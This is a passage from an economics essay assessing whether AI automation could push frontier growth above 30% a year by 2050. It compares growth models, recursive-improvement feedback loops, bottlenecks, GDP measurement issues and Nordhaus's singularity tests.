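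Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, conceded in the discussion below Garfinkel's essay that errors in the year 1 figure could erase the early acceleration, but he still preferred a continuous process with large random shocks. He argued that a history made of separate steps has more adjustable numbers, and that a long list of differences makes a sudden break less likely unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within a few centuries, whether or not anyone can fully explain it, probably because some changes set off others. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested an exponent of one, while any value above zero still produces unlimited acceleration. But he accepted that growth may have risen in episodes, and that those episodes may all be over.

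Europe's uneven development makes it harder to believe that world population or a single event around 1800 explains why growth accelerated, because neither can explain why neighbouring regions diverged. Karayalcin (2011), in *Property Rights and The First Great Divergence*, notes that some regions escaped the Malthusian trap centuries before the industrial revolution while others stagnated, and that scholars have not agreed on why.

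The most plausible account of income per person at the frontier seems to be that a growing, better-connected population made a breakthrough more likely, while institutions and energy largely determined when and where it came. The long stretches of steady British growth on either side of 1822 support the role of institutions and energy more than that of population. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that a history of separate jumps would weaken his case for explosive growth only somewhat, because another jump could follow. Another jump is possible, but a forecaster who doesn't know what caused the last one has little basis for predicting when the next will come.

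The explanations can be compared by what they imply for growth per person at the frontier if no transformative AI arrives before 2050.

| Explanation | Growth per person to 2050 without transformative AI | What would restart acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas feedback, broken by the demographic transition, with ideas getting harder to find | 1.5–2% a year, falling slowly as growth in researchers slows | Extra output again producing extra researchers, human or artificial |
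| Ideas feedback, with ideas no harder to find than before | About 2%, rising only if the number of researchers rises | Sustained growth in the number of researchers |
| Better institutions for invention | About 2%, slowing once the share of people doing research stops rising | Another large rise in that share, which has an upper limit |
| Coal and later fuels | About 2%, or less as the gains run out | A much cheaper source of energy with equally wide uses |
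| Organised science or another new method of production | About 2% while the method keeps yielding improvements | A new method that improves several times faster |

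## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

The feedback behind the old acceleration ended when extra output stopped bringing extra people, but machines could restore it. If machines can do everything a worker does, an economy can use its output to build more of them, and labour becomes an accumulable input, one that grows when more output is available. The new machines would raise output, part of which could be used to build still more. Some could do research, so ideas would also increase as the economy grew.

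In most formal versions of this argument, growth would rise, but how far and how soon depend on quantities that can't be inferred from the history of growth.

### Machines that build machines

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts the main models into one framework, centred on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity between capital and labour is currently one or less, so a firm that keeps adding machines without adding workers gains less and less from each additional machine. Lasting growth then requires technology that makes workers more productive, and in the leading economies such technology has advanced by about 2% a year. If the elasticity is above one, capital can drive growth without more workers or better technology.

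In the simplest case machines replace workers completely, and output is

Y = A·K

Here K is the stock of capital, meaning all machines, buildings and equipment, and A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. If people save a share s of output and a share d of the capital wears out each year, capital increases by s·A·K − d·K. Dividing by K gives

growth rate of K = s·A − d

With A constant, output grows at the same rate.

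Suppose people save 25% of output, depreciation is 5% a year and a unit of capital produces a third of its value each year. Growth is then 8.3% minus 5%, or 3.3%, which is close to the present growth of world output. Full automation under these assumptions would hardly change the growth rate. For growth of 30%, the saving rate times the productivity of capital must reach 35%, so capital has to become about 4.2 times as productive. Saving more can't achieve this alone, because people would have to save 105% of output. A 4.2-fold improvement takes about 72 years at 2% a year and 8 years at 20%.

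These dates are for growth in capital. Output grows faster than capital while A is rising, because there are more machines and each produces more. With 20% annual improvement, output growth would start at about 24% and pass 30% within three years. But A covers roads, houses and power stations as well as computers, and the record contains no sign that all of these could improve by 20% a year. Explosive growth is more plausible if fast-improving machines come to make up most of the capital stock, or if automation itself makes capital much more productive.

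The formula treats all capital as identical, assumes new capital is productive immediately, and ignores land and any tasks that resist automation. It also holds saving constant, although people who expect to be far richer might save less. Trammell and Korinek show that, on standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving doesn't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

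Their framework also separates growth in machines from growth in consumption. Machines might be able to build other machines while consumer goods still need human labour. In one such case, if capital earns a third of the income in the consumer sector, consumption grows a third as fast as capital, so 30% annual growth in machines would raise consumption by 10% a year.

Adding land makes the long-run rate a poor guide to the next few decades. If land receives 5% of income and automated capital the other 95%, Trammell and Korinek's long-run growth rate is 20 times the growth rate of technology. Technology that improves by 1% a year would eventually produce 20% growth. But with the saving, depreciation and initial output per unit of capital used above, full automation in 2026 would give growth of about 6% in 2050, and growth would take some 160 years to reach 15%.

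### The price of an artificial worker

Whether automation makes capital much more productive depends largely on the cost of a machine that can replace a person. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how low that cost would have to be, even if technology stopped improving. In their model, workers, human or artificial, have a weight of 70% in production and other capital 30%. The economy invests part of its output in more artificial workers. World output grows by more than 30% a year if the cost of building one satisfies

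c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

With 20% saving, the limit is about $15,000, which is also Erdil and Besiroglu's rough estimate of the actual cost. They assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations per second, and that AI programs could do the same work with the same amount of computation.

An estimate that falls exactly on the threshold makes the forecast very sensitive to errors. In the model, growth before depreciation is proportional to s/c^0.7, which gives these rates with 20% saving:

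| Cost of an artificial worker | Growth before depreciation, % a year | Growth after 5% depreciation, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 65 | 60 |
| $15,000 | 30 | 25 |
| $50,000 | 13 | 8 |
| $150,000 | 6 | 1 |

Erdil and Besiroglu ignore depreciation because they consider it much smaller than 30%, but computer chips go out of date within several years. If capital lost 10% of its value each year, growth at $15,000 would be 20% instead of 30%. The estimate covers computing and electricity but not a robot body, so it leaves out part of the cost of replacing a nurse or a bricklayer. Another assumption lowers their growth estimate: they hold the price of computing hardware constant, although it has fallen for decades. Halving the cost would raise growth before depreciation by about 60%. They also find that taking a few years longer to put artificial workers to use reduces the growth rate only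 slightly.

An older model gives a higher figure because of falling prices. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3% a year to roughly 40%, his estimate of the rate at which computing improves.

Machines that can do all of a worker's tasks could become cheap enough to replace everyone while still being far too expensive to produce explosive growth. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, such a machine becomes worth building once there is enough other capital per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put American capital at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 per worker. If capital earns 30% of income, the machine would be worth building at any price below about $1 million. But at that price, investment in these machines would produce growth of less than 2% a year, even before depreciation.

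Trammell and Korinek reach a more hopeful conclusion for the theory. Wages rise as technology improves, so even expensive machines will eventually be cheaper than people, if someone can build them. Full automation is therefore likely at some point, but that could be long after 2050.

In most of these models, output per person grows almost as fast as total output, because machines multiply while the population changes little. Average income would then be a poor measure of what workers earn, because labour's share of income falls towards zero when machines can easily replace workers. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall.

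### When research outruns diminishing returns

So far the machines have only produced goods. If they also do research, technology improves faster as output grows, although each further improvement is harder to find. Let r be the return to research, the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort is permanently 1% higher. In the earlier research equation, r equals λ/(1−φ). Let β be the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1% and technology stays the same.

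Now double both capital and research effort. The extra capital multiplies output by 2^β, and the extra research eventually multiplies it by 2^r. Output more than doubles if

r + β > 1

This is Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for increasing returns. When it holds, each doubling of output is more than enough to double inputs again, and growth accelerates.

They take an r of 0.32 for the American economy from the study by Bloom and colleagues. While people do most of the work, β is about one third, so r and β would sum to only 0.65 even in an economy that could buy research effort as freely as machines. If machines do everything, β should be close to one, because a second factory with its own robots can produce as much as the first. Full automation would then raise the sum to about 1.32, which could restore the increasing returns that the demographic transition removed. The sum would still exceed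 one if β were as low as 0.7.

Increasing returns make growth rise, but not necessarily soon. Suppose the economy that grows by 3.3% with full automation also improves the productivity of its capital by a further 1% a year at first, and research effort keeps pace with output. If r is 0.32 and no research is duplicated, output grows by about 8% a year in 2050 and passes 30% around 2080. With the values in Charles Jones's simulations, which imply an r of 1.5, growth is about 10% in 2050 and passes 30% in the mid-2060s. Both calculations assume that machines take over all work in 2026, which they have not done. Growth would reach 30% by 2050 only if this feedback started much faster, either because artificial workers were very cheap or because technology improved by far more than 1% a year.

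Automation could provide some of that start through a level effect. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that automating a large part of the economy quickly would raise output sharply, even if growth later fell back. Output would have to rise nearly fourteenfold to sustain 30% annual growth for a decade, but a smaller gain could still produce a year or two of explosive growth.

Trammell and Korinek are much more certain about the effect of automating production than about the effect of automating research alone. In almost all the models they survey, growth rises when machines can reproduce themselves. Automating research may also raise growth, but constraints on discovery can keep it bounded if people still have to produce the goods. Yet AI companies are trying to automate their own research first, so the effect of automating research is more likely to be tested soon.

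### Loops through software, chips and the economy

AI systems that improve AI software could start an acceleration without waiting for new factories, because new software can be copied onto existing chips immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge it again. Experiments still need computing power, and training needs data, so a fixed stock of either can slow the loop.

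The other feedback loops work through physical investment. The research organisation Forethought has estimated the chance that each of three loops could sustain accelerating AI progress on its own once AI research is automated.

| Loop | What AI does | What it has to wait for | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms | Experiments and data | about 50% |
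| Chip technology | Designs better chips | New designs and production processes | about 65% |
| Chip production | Makes more chips | Factories, machinery and power | about 80% |

Forethought is least sure of the fastest loop. This fits the condition for increasing returns, because a company can double chip production by building a second factory, but it has to find new ideas to double the efficiency of its software. Forethought's probabilities are judgements supported by qualitative argument, so the ranking deserves more weight than the numbers. They are also probabilities of faster AI progress, which may not lead to faster economic growth.

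Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises the pace of further discoveries in that technology by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. If only one technology improved, its growth rate would fall, because its effect on itself is less than one for one. But when both improve by 1%, the pace of discovery in each rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates increase.

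*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to a network of research sectors. It adds a loop through the whole economy, in which higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth accelerates if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, the equations reach infinite output within six years if software research is fully automated along with 5% of the work in other sectors.

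The simulation makes acceleration by 2050 look possible even if full automation of software research is more than a decade away. But the six years begin only once that automation is complete, and the model must break down before they end. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't reverse the finding if the automation of other tasks advances quickly enough, but whether it will is as uncertain as the rest of the forecast.

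It also matters whether more research by AI means better research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a standard model in which enough first-year students always outperform a leading AI researcher. In its replacement model, AI can improve in two ways. Greater efficiency yields more research from the same computing power and works like population growth among artificial researchers. Greater capability widens the range of research tasks AI can do. A million copies of a program may greatly speed up coding without helping to choose which experiment to run.

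Economic models also differ in how much investment they expect. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, which combines AI development, automation and investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the model produces surges in growth more easily than expected and supports much larger investment in AI, which they interpret as grounds for moderate optimism. According to *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025), Epoch has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year once certain preconditions are met, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years. The models that predict very high growth assume that AI eventually replaces most human labour, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much work AI will do and by when.

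### How strong the software loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining. By self-sustaining acceleration they mean that AI progress would speed up even if outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute stopped growing. Their condition is a product of three quantities:

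return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to train a system of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at one, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built from many AI tests. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

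The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey for another recent model, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came with the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and they note that engineers' labour is only part of what research needs.

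They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening. The return on the latest few of the 16 points could be much higher than the average, since the most recent systems can do more of the work.

The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculated. Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up. The calculation also leaves out OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), a group that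 evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may produce only a brief spurt. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation needed to train a system, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's computation to almost nothing, overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stops rising, because the other process still needs as much computation as before. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Such agents may make the easy improvements quickly and leave the difficult ones to people.

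Faster progress in AI may also do little for GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the broad abilities that raise output across the economy from narrow ones, such as improving algorithms, which are all the software loop needs. AI could therefore improve very rapidly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while remaining mediocre at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, although discoveries from a narrow acceleration could help bring about a broad one.

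The loop through the economy could compensate for a weak software loop if AI raised output enough. At 9% per point, the software loop has a little over half the strength it needs. By Cunningham and colleagues' equations, each point on the index would have to raise output by about 4% to make up the difference, if computing accounts for two thirds of research spending and we ignore the effect of extra data. Gains of that size would have nearly doubled the world economy over the 16 points added since February 2025.

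The same loop works on a smaller scale within AI companies. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, and investors have supplied even more money, so better models already help pay for more chips. This can speed up AI progress for some years without any visible change in GDP. But companies can't keep tripling their spending once it is a large share of the economy, unless the economy also starts growing much faster.

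### What the record since 1650 contributes

History gives the theory some support, since the semi-endogenous model can account for both the earlier acceleration and its end. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the model correctly implies a ceiling on long-run growth of about 3% a year, near the highest rate at which population has grown. It would be odd to accept the model's account of the past but dismiss its prediction of what would happen if artificial workers became plentiful.

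That prediction still applies the model well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it. Every economy in the record since 1650 needed people for most of its work and nearly all of its research. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this problem, which is one reason they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) is harsher, and treats both their review and Davidson's report as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

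Since the early nineteenth century, machines have taken over much of the work of weaving, farming and calculation, but frontier growth per person has not risen since about 1900. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explain how this is possible in a model that Erdil and Besiroglu summarise. As machines make some tasks cheap, the tasks that still need people increasingly limit output. More partial automation is therefore not a reason to expect faster growth. The theory predicts a break from this pattern only when capital can replace labour easily enough to drive growth alone, which it has not been able to do in the economies that economists have measured.

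The analogy with the old feedback is even weaker if population did not cause the upturn of 1822. If coal or better institutions raised British growth, AI might also raise growth as another powerful new method, but a repeat of that rise would bring growth per person to only 7% to 8%. A forecast near 30% has to rest on the theory, which requires artificial workers that are cheap, can do nearly all kinds of work, and are widely used early enough for growth to build before 2050.

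## What could hold growth below 30%

Even if cheap artificial workers could do nearly every job, the work left to people could limit how fast the economy grows. In the model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, this happens because tasks are complements, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. A hospital with instant, free diagnosis but no extra nurses can treat only a few more patients. Spending shifts to the tasks that are still hard to improve, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. In a passage quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, Aghion and his co-authors conclude that this effect can keep growth steady even when automation is nearly complete. It can also prevent explosive growth when AI automates research, but they found that growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

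### How much the remaining tasks matter

Charles Jones later took the idea to American data with Christopher Tonetti, his colleague at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start with an extreme case. Let s be the share of today's costs that goes to some group of tasks, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If machines begin to do those tasks with unlimited productivity and nothing else changes, output multiplies by

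(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is one. Unlimited productivity in half of all tasks would then at most double output, which is 7% growth a year if the change takes ten years. Unlimited productivity in 90% of tasks would raise output at most tenfold, or 26% a year over the same period. Growth of 30% a year for ten years would raise output nearly fourteenfold, and machines would have to take over about 93% of tasks to make that possible.

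"Nothing else changes" means the displaced workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, those tasks limit output less. If people did all the work at the start and are equally good at every task, this move changes the exponent to 1/(1−σ), which squares the gains when σ is 0.5.

| Elasticity σ | Displaced workers | Gain from half of tasks | Gain from 90% of tasks | Share of tasks needed for ten years at 30% |
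|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | stay idle | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | move | 2.7-fold | 27-fold | 84% |
| 0.5 | stay idle | 2-fold | 10-fold | 93% |
| 0.5 | move | 4-fold | 100-fold | 73% |
| 2/3 | stay idle | 4-fold | 100-fold | 73% |
| 2/3 | move | 8-fold | 1,000-fold | 58% |

Growth therefore depends about as much on what displaced workers do as on the elasticity. The outcome will probably fall between the two cases, since a programmer needs time to retrain as an electrician. In every row, growth from this source ends when machines stop taking over new tasks.

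Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity σ at 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below one, and they treat those estimates as an upper limit for σ because firms can also change which tasks machines do. Spending on computers also suggests a low elasticity. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become would have predicted that American growth would stay at 2%. They probably would not have. But computers did only some tasks, so we can't tell from their history how many AI will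 take over.

### Jones and Tonetti on past automation

To measure that process, Jones and Tonetti used American production accounts covering private business from 1950 to 2023, farming over nearly the same period, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. Because no statistical agency counts automated tasks, they asked ChatGPT to list tasks that each industry has always needed and to estimate, decade by decade, how much of each task machines did. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year.

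One estimate is that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Automation raised growth mainly by moving work from people to these faster-improving machines. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, however good the machines became at the third of tasks they already did.

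These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the result would disappear. The figures are also still changing between drafts. Jones and Tonetti's January version had a lead of at least five points across industries, on a slightly different comparison, and the March version has a lead of at least three.

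Still, the equations help show how unusual 30% growth would be. If labour's share of income stays constant, the share of tasks left to people would have to shrink by about 18% a year. That is more than ten times the rate in private business since 1950, and over four times the rate in computer manufacturing, the fastest industry studied.

To project future growth, they add feedback between output and research to the model, with research improving machines faster than it improves people. They then run the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

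If machines everywhere keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. It makes no visible difference for the first 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or leave 3% of tasks to people forever. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

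The newer figures in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk Charles Jones gave in May 2026, are higher. In the fast case, growth reaches 13% by 2040, and income rises from 3.2 times its old trend in 2040 to 23.5 times in 2050. That requires average growth of about 24% a year, and since growth starts the decade at 13% and keeps rising, it must pass 30% before 2050. So a model designed to show how bottlenecks slow growth includes a path to explosive growth by mid-century. But that path starts in 2020, with growth already at 4.7%. If machines everywhere began improving at the fast-case rate in 2026 instead, growth would reach 30% a few years after 2050.

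*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects robots as capable as a typical human worker around the end of this decade. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks no longer involve human labour. The same is true in the model after full automation, so the dispute is about when full automation will arrive. Much of the evidence for an early date comes from AI's progress on cognitive tests, and Bayesian Investor assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern.

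### Benjamin Jones and Davidson

Benjamin Jones made the case for bottlenecks in his review of Davidson's report. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. But farming has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent, so even such high productivity now barely affects total output. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year, while productivity growth in the whole economy has, if anything, slowed.

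Jones doubts that automating every task would be enough to raise growth to 30%. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster, and it may cause traffic jams. Large gains would require a much faster way to travel, which people or machines would first have to invent.

Davidson answered that many gains need little new infrastructure. Once one program matches the best doctors or teachers, copies of it can serve everyone. Such programs could also guide plumbers and factory workers step by step, and later direct robots. He added that average world income is about $10,000 a year, while some people consume over $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of 30% growth.

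Jones replied that the comparison with rich people is about catch-up growth, and that poor countries lag mainly because of problems such as corruption and insecure property rights, which AI does not obviously solve. This objection seems decisive for a forecast of frontier income.

In their disagreement about services, Jones calculated that unlimited productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple income. If displaced workers stay idle, Davidson's result corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two thirds, the value he used, and Jones's to about 0.37. If displaced workers could all move to other tasks, income would triple on Jones's figure and rise eightfold on Davidson's. Those increases would sustain 30% annual growth for about four years and eight years, respectively.

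Davidson and Jones ended closer to agreement than they began. Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth based on services alone, though he thought AI could then provide other things people value, such as much longer lives. Jones said 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, seemed more plausible than sustained growth at that rate.

### If people work less or want other things

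Another reviewer of Davidson's report thought AI might cause explosive growth in productivity but not in output. As people have become more productive, they have chosen to work fewer hours. If productivity rose 30% a year and a third of the gain went into wages, pay would double about every seven years, and someone who started work at 21 could retire by 35. If people cut the labour and capital they supply as fast as productivity rose, GWP would not grow. The reviewer put the chance of explosive growth, assuming AI that can do every task, at about 20% for productivity and roughly zero for GWP.

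The supply of labour and capital would have to fall by 23% every year to cancel 30% productivity growth. A smaller change, such as halving working hours over ten years, would lower growth from 30% to about 21% at the lowest, and only until hours stopped falling. Davidson replied that if machines do the work, human hours hardly affect output. The reviewer agreed in principle, but asked why people would keep building machines once they had all the robot servants they could use.

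The reviewer's second argument was that overall growth slows as spending shifts toward products whose productivity rises slowly. Suppose the economy makes two products, and productivity rises 50% a year in the first and 10% in the second. If spending is evenly split, overall productivity grows 30%. But people want some of both, so they spend a smaller share of their money on the first as it gets cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5 between the two, that share falls to about 18% after ten years, and overall growth falls to about 17%. In the long run, growth approaches 10%, the rate of the slower product.

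New products could counteract this by attracting spending to goods that are still improving fast. Davidson suggested that people would also want robots for medical research and military advantage, and might never feel they had enough for either. The reviewer accepted that demand for health may have no limit, and that the drag from demand might become decisive only after productivity had risen a hundredfold or a thousandfold. This is hard to reconcile with a probability near zero, because a decade of 30% growth would fall well short of a hundredfold rise.

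### Energy, time, rules and human service

Erdil and Besiroglu list regulation and physical bottlenecks among their open questions. Some of these obstacles cap output, while others slow or delay its growth.

The difficulty of building power stations and grids fast enough could hold growth below 30% a year. Even if output per unit of energy rose by 5% a year, 30% growth would need 24% more energy each year, or about 8.5 times as much after a decade. The total energy available limits output in the long run, but sunlight reaching the Earth carries thousands of times more energy than people use, so that limit is too high to matter by 2050.

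Raw materials also limit the level of output, at least for an economy that keeps making the same things. The historian Ian Morris, whom the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, says the world lacks the resources to produce thirty times today's GDP the way it produces GDP now. He was describing a century of growth at 3.5%. At 30%, output would reach that level in 13 years, leaving far less time to find substitutes. The usual reply is that GDP measures value, not weight, so better medicine or software can raise it without a matching rise in mining. This works for services but doesn't help much with an explosion that depends on building billions of robots.

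Construction delays slow growth for as long as they persist, because machines under construction can't yet help to build others. Suppose that, in the simple full-automation model with 5% depreciation, investment is just high enough for 30% growth when new capital works immediately. If all capital takes one year to build, growth falls to 23%. If it takes two years, growth is 19%, and if it takes five, 13%. These losses are larger than the slight one Erdil and Besiroglu found for delays in putting artificial workers to use, but here the delay affects every kind of capital. Robots that work around the clock might shorten construction, and more productive capital could make up for the delay. With a two-year delay, the yield on investment would have to be about 1.8 times as high to restore 30% growth.

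Experiments slow growth in a similar way. Benjamin Jones notes that if an AI system needs a larger particle collider to test its theories, everyone has to wait for the collider. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises his later argument that, in research as a whole, the steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can contribute by improving the others. Suppose each new generation of a technology needs five years of testing before work on the next can start. To sustain growth of 30% a year, each generation would have to be 3.7 times as productive as the last. Laboratories can gain more from each round of testing by running more trials at once and using simulations to choose better ones. This helps least when each trial depends on the result of the one before, as with drugs whose effects take years to appear.

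Regulation would mainly delay explosive growth. Jones expects pilots, doctors, lawyers and unionised government workers to resist technology that makes their skills worthless, and governments already struggle to protect displaced workers at ordinary growth rates. Davidson agreed that this resistance could cause significant delays but thought it would not prevent explosive growth permanently. If one region allowed full automation, it would grow explosively until others copied it or it produced most of the world's output.

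A single booming region could take a long time to raise world growth to explosive rates. Suppose the region starts with 1% of world output and grows 30% a year while everyone else grows 3%. World growth takes about 26 years to reach 25%, which is after 2050 even if the boom starts now. If the region starts with a quarter of world output, it takes 11 years. Growth in frontier income per person could become explosive much sooner, provided the region was already about as rich as the leaders. A small region would also depend on imported chips and minerals, so rules elsewhere could hold it back.

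Demand for human service can cap output even where machines could do the work. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet customers still pay baristas, whose wages rise with incomes elsewhere in the economy. If people always insist on human care or human sport, growth eventually slows to the rate at which humans get better at providing them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

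But that ceiling may be high. If human service makes up a tenth of today's costs and displaced workers can move into it, output can still rise 27-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, more than a decade of 30% growth requires. If those workers stay idle, output can't triple. Bayesian Investor also argues that the services people are likely to reserve for humans aren't needed to build more machines. If so, a shortage of them wouldn't slow growth in machines, but consumers would still notice it.

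### What GDP would record

Statisticians calculate real GDP by dividing spending on each kind of product by a price index. If the index doesn't fully account for an improvement in quality, it overstates the product's price and measured growth is too low. An error of a few points a year could hide the beginning of a boom. But to make 30% growth look like 3%, price indexes would have to leave out improvements worth about 26% a year across the whole economy, and errors that large would be hard to overlook.

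Free products are a bigger gap in what GDP measures. If a family replaces a paid tutor with a free program, GDP falls by the tutor's fees even if the child learns more. GDP may return to its old level if the tutor finds other work, but it still won't include the extra learning. A boom made up largely of free advice and entertainment could therefore improve people's lives much more than it raised measured income.

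The falling share of cheap goods, by contrast, mostly reflects what people value. In the two-product example, measured growth falls from 30% to 17% although productivity in each product keeps rising as fast as before. The slowdown is real in the sense that people care less about getting more of a product they already have in abundance. An index that kept the first year's prices would show nearly 30% growth even in the tenth year, because it would value the cheap product as if it were still scarce. Statistical agencies avoid much of this overstatement by updating the weights often.

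GDP can also make a boom look larger than it is. It counts every new machine, including replacements for worn-out ones. If a growing share of output consisted of chips that last a few years, GDP would rise faster than the amount left for people to consume. Paid services that replace unpaid work have a similar effect. When a household rents a robot to do the cleaning it used to do itself, GDP rises by the full rent even though the same amount of cleaning gets done.

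In his exchange with Benjamin Jones, Davidson proposed separating human GDP from a broader measure that includes what AIs and robots consume. He thought the broader measure could grow 30% a year for longer than human GDP could. If most of the extra output went to maintaining and building machines, total GDP divided by the number of people would greatly overstate how much better off people were. A forecast of living standards in 2050 should therefore use the human measure.

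## Comparing the forecast with present data, experts and markets

An economy on its way to 30% growth should change in other ways first. If machines were replacing workers throughout production, more of the economy's income would go to the owners of capital, firms would spend more on computers and electricity, and output per hour of work would climb. Trammell and Korinek expect full automation to end the regularities known as the Kaldor facts, which have long held in rich economies and include steady growth and a roughly constant split of income between labour and capital. Lenders might react even earlier if they expected a boom.

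### Nordhaus's seven tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) turned this idea into seven tests, using American data that mostly end around 2014. He defines a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. In his model, output comes from labour and from information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, firms shift towards information capital and growth keeps rising. When Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, capital that improved by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth exploded after about 70 years. It passed 20% at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%.

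One of the tests concerns consumers, and the other six concern production.

| Test | What an approaching singularity should produce | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | A shift towards products whose prices fall fastest | Negative: a slight shift away from them, 1929–2012 |
| Substitution | An elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous: close to one |
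| Productivity | Rising growth | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | A rising share | Positive: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital per unit of output | An accelerating rise | Negative: a slow fall since 1960 |
| Information capital | A rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than a century from dominance |
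| Mismeasurement | Faster productivity growth in industries outside information technology | Negative |

The last test addresses the complaint that statisticians undercount improvements in computers. If they did, the industries that use computers would seem to be getting more and more output from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this. He also extended the trends in the two positive tests and found that capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

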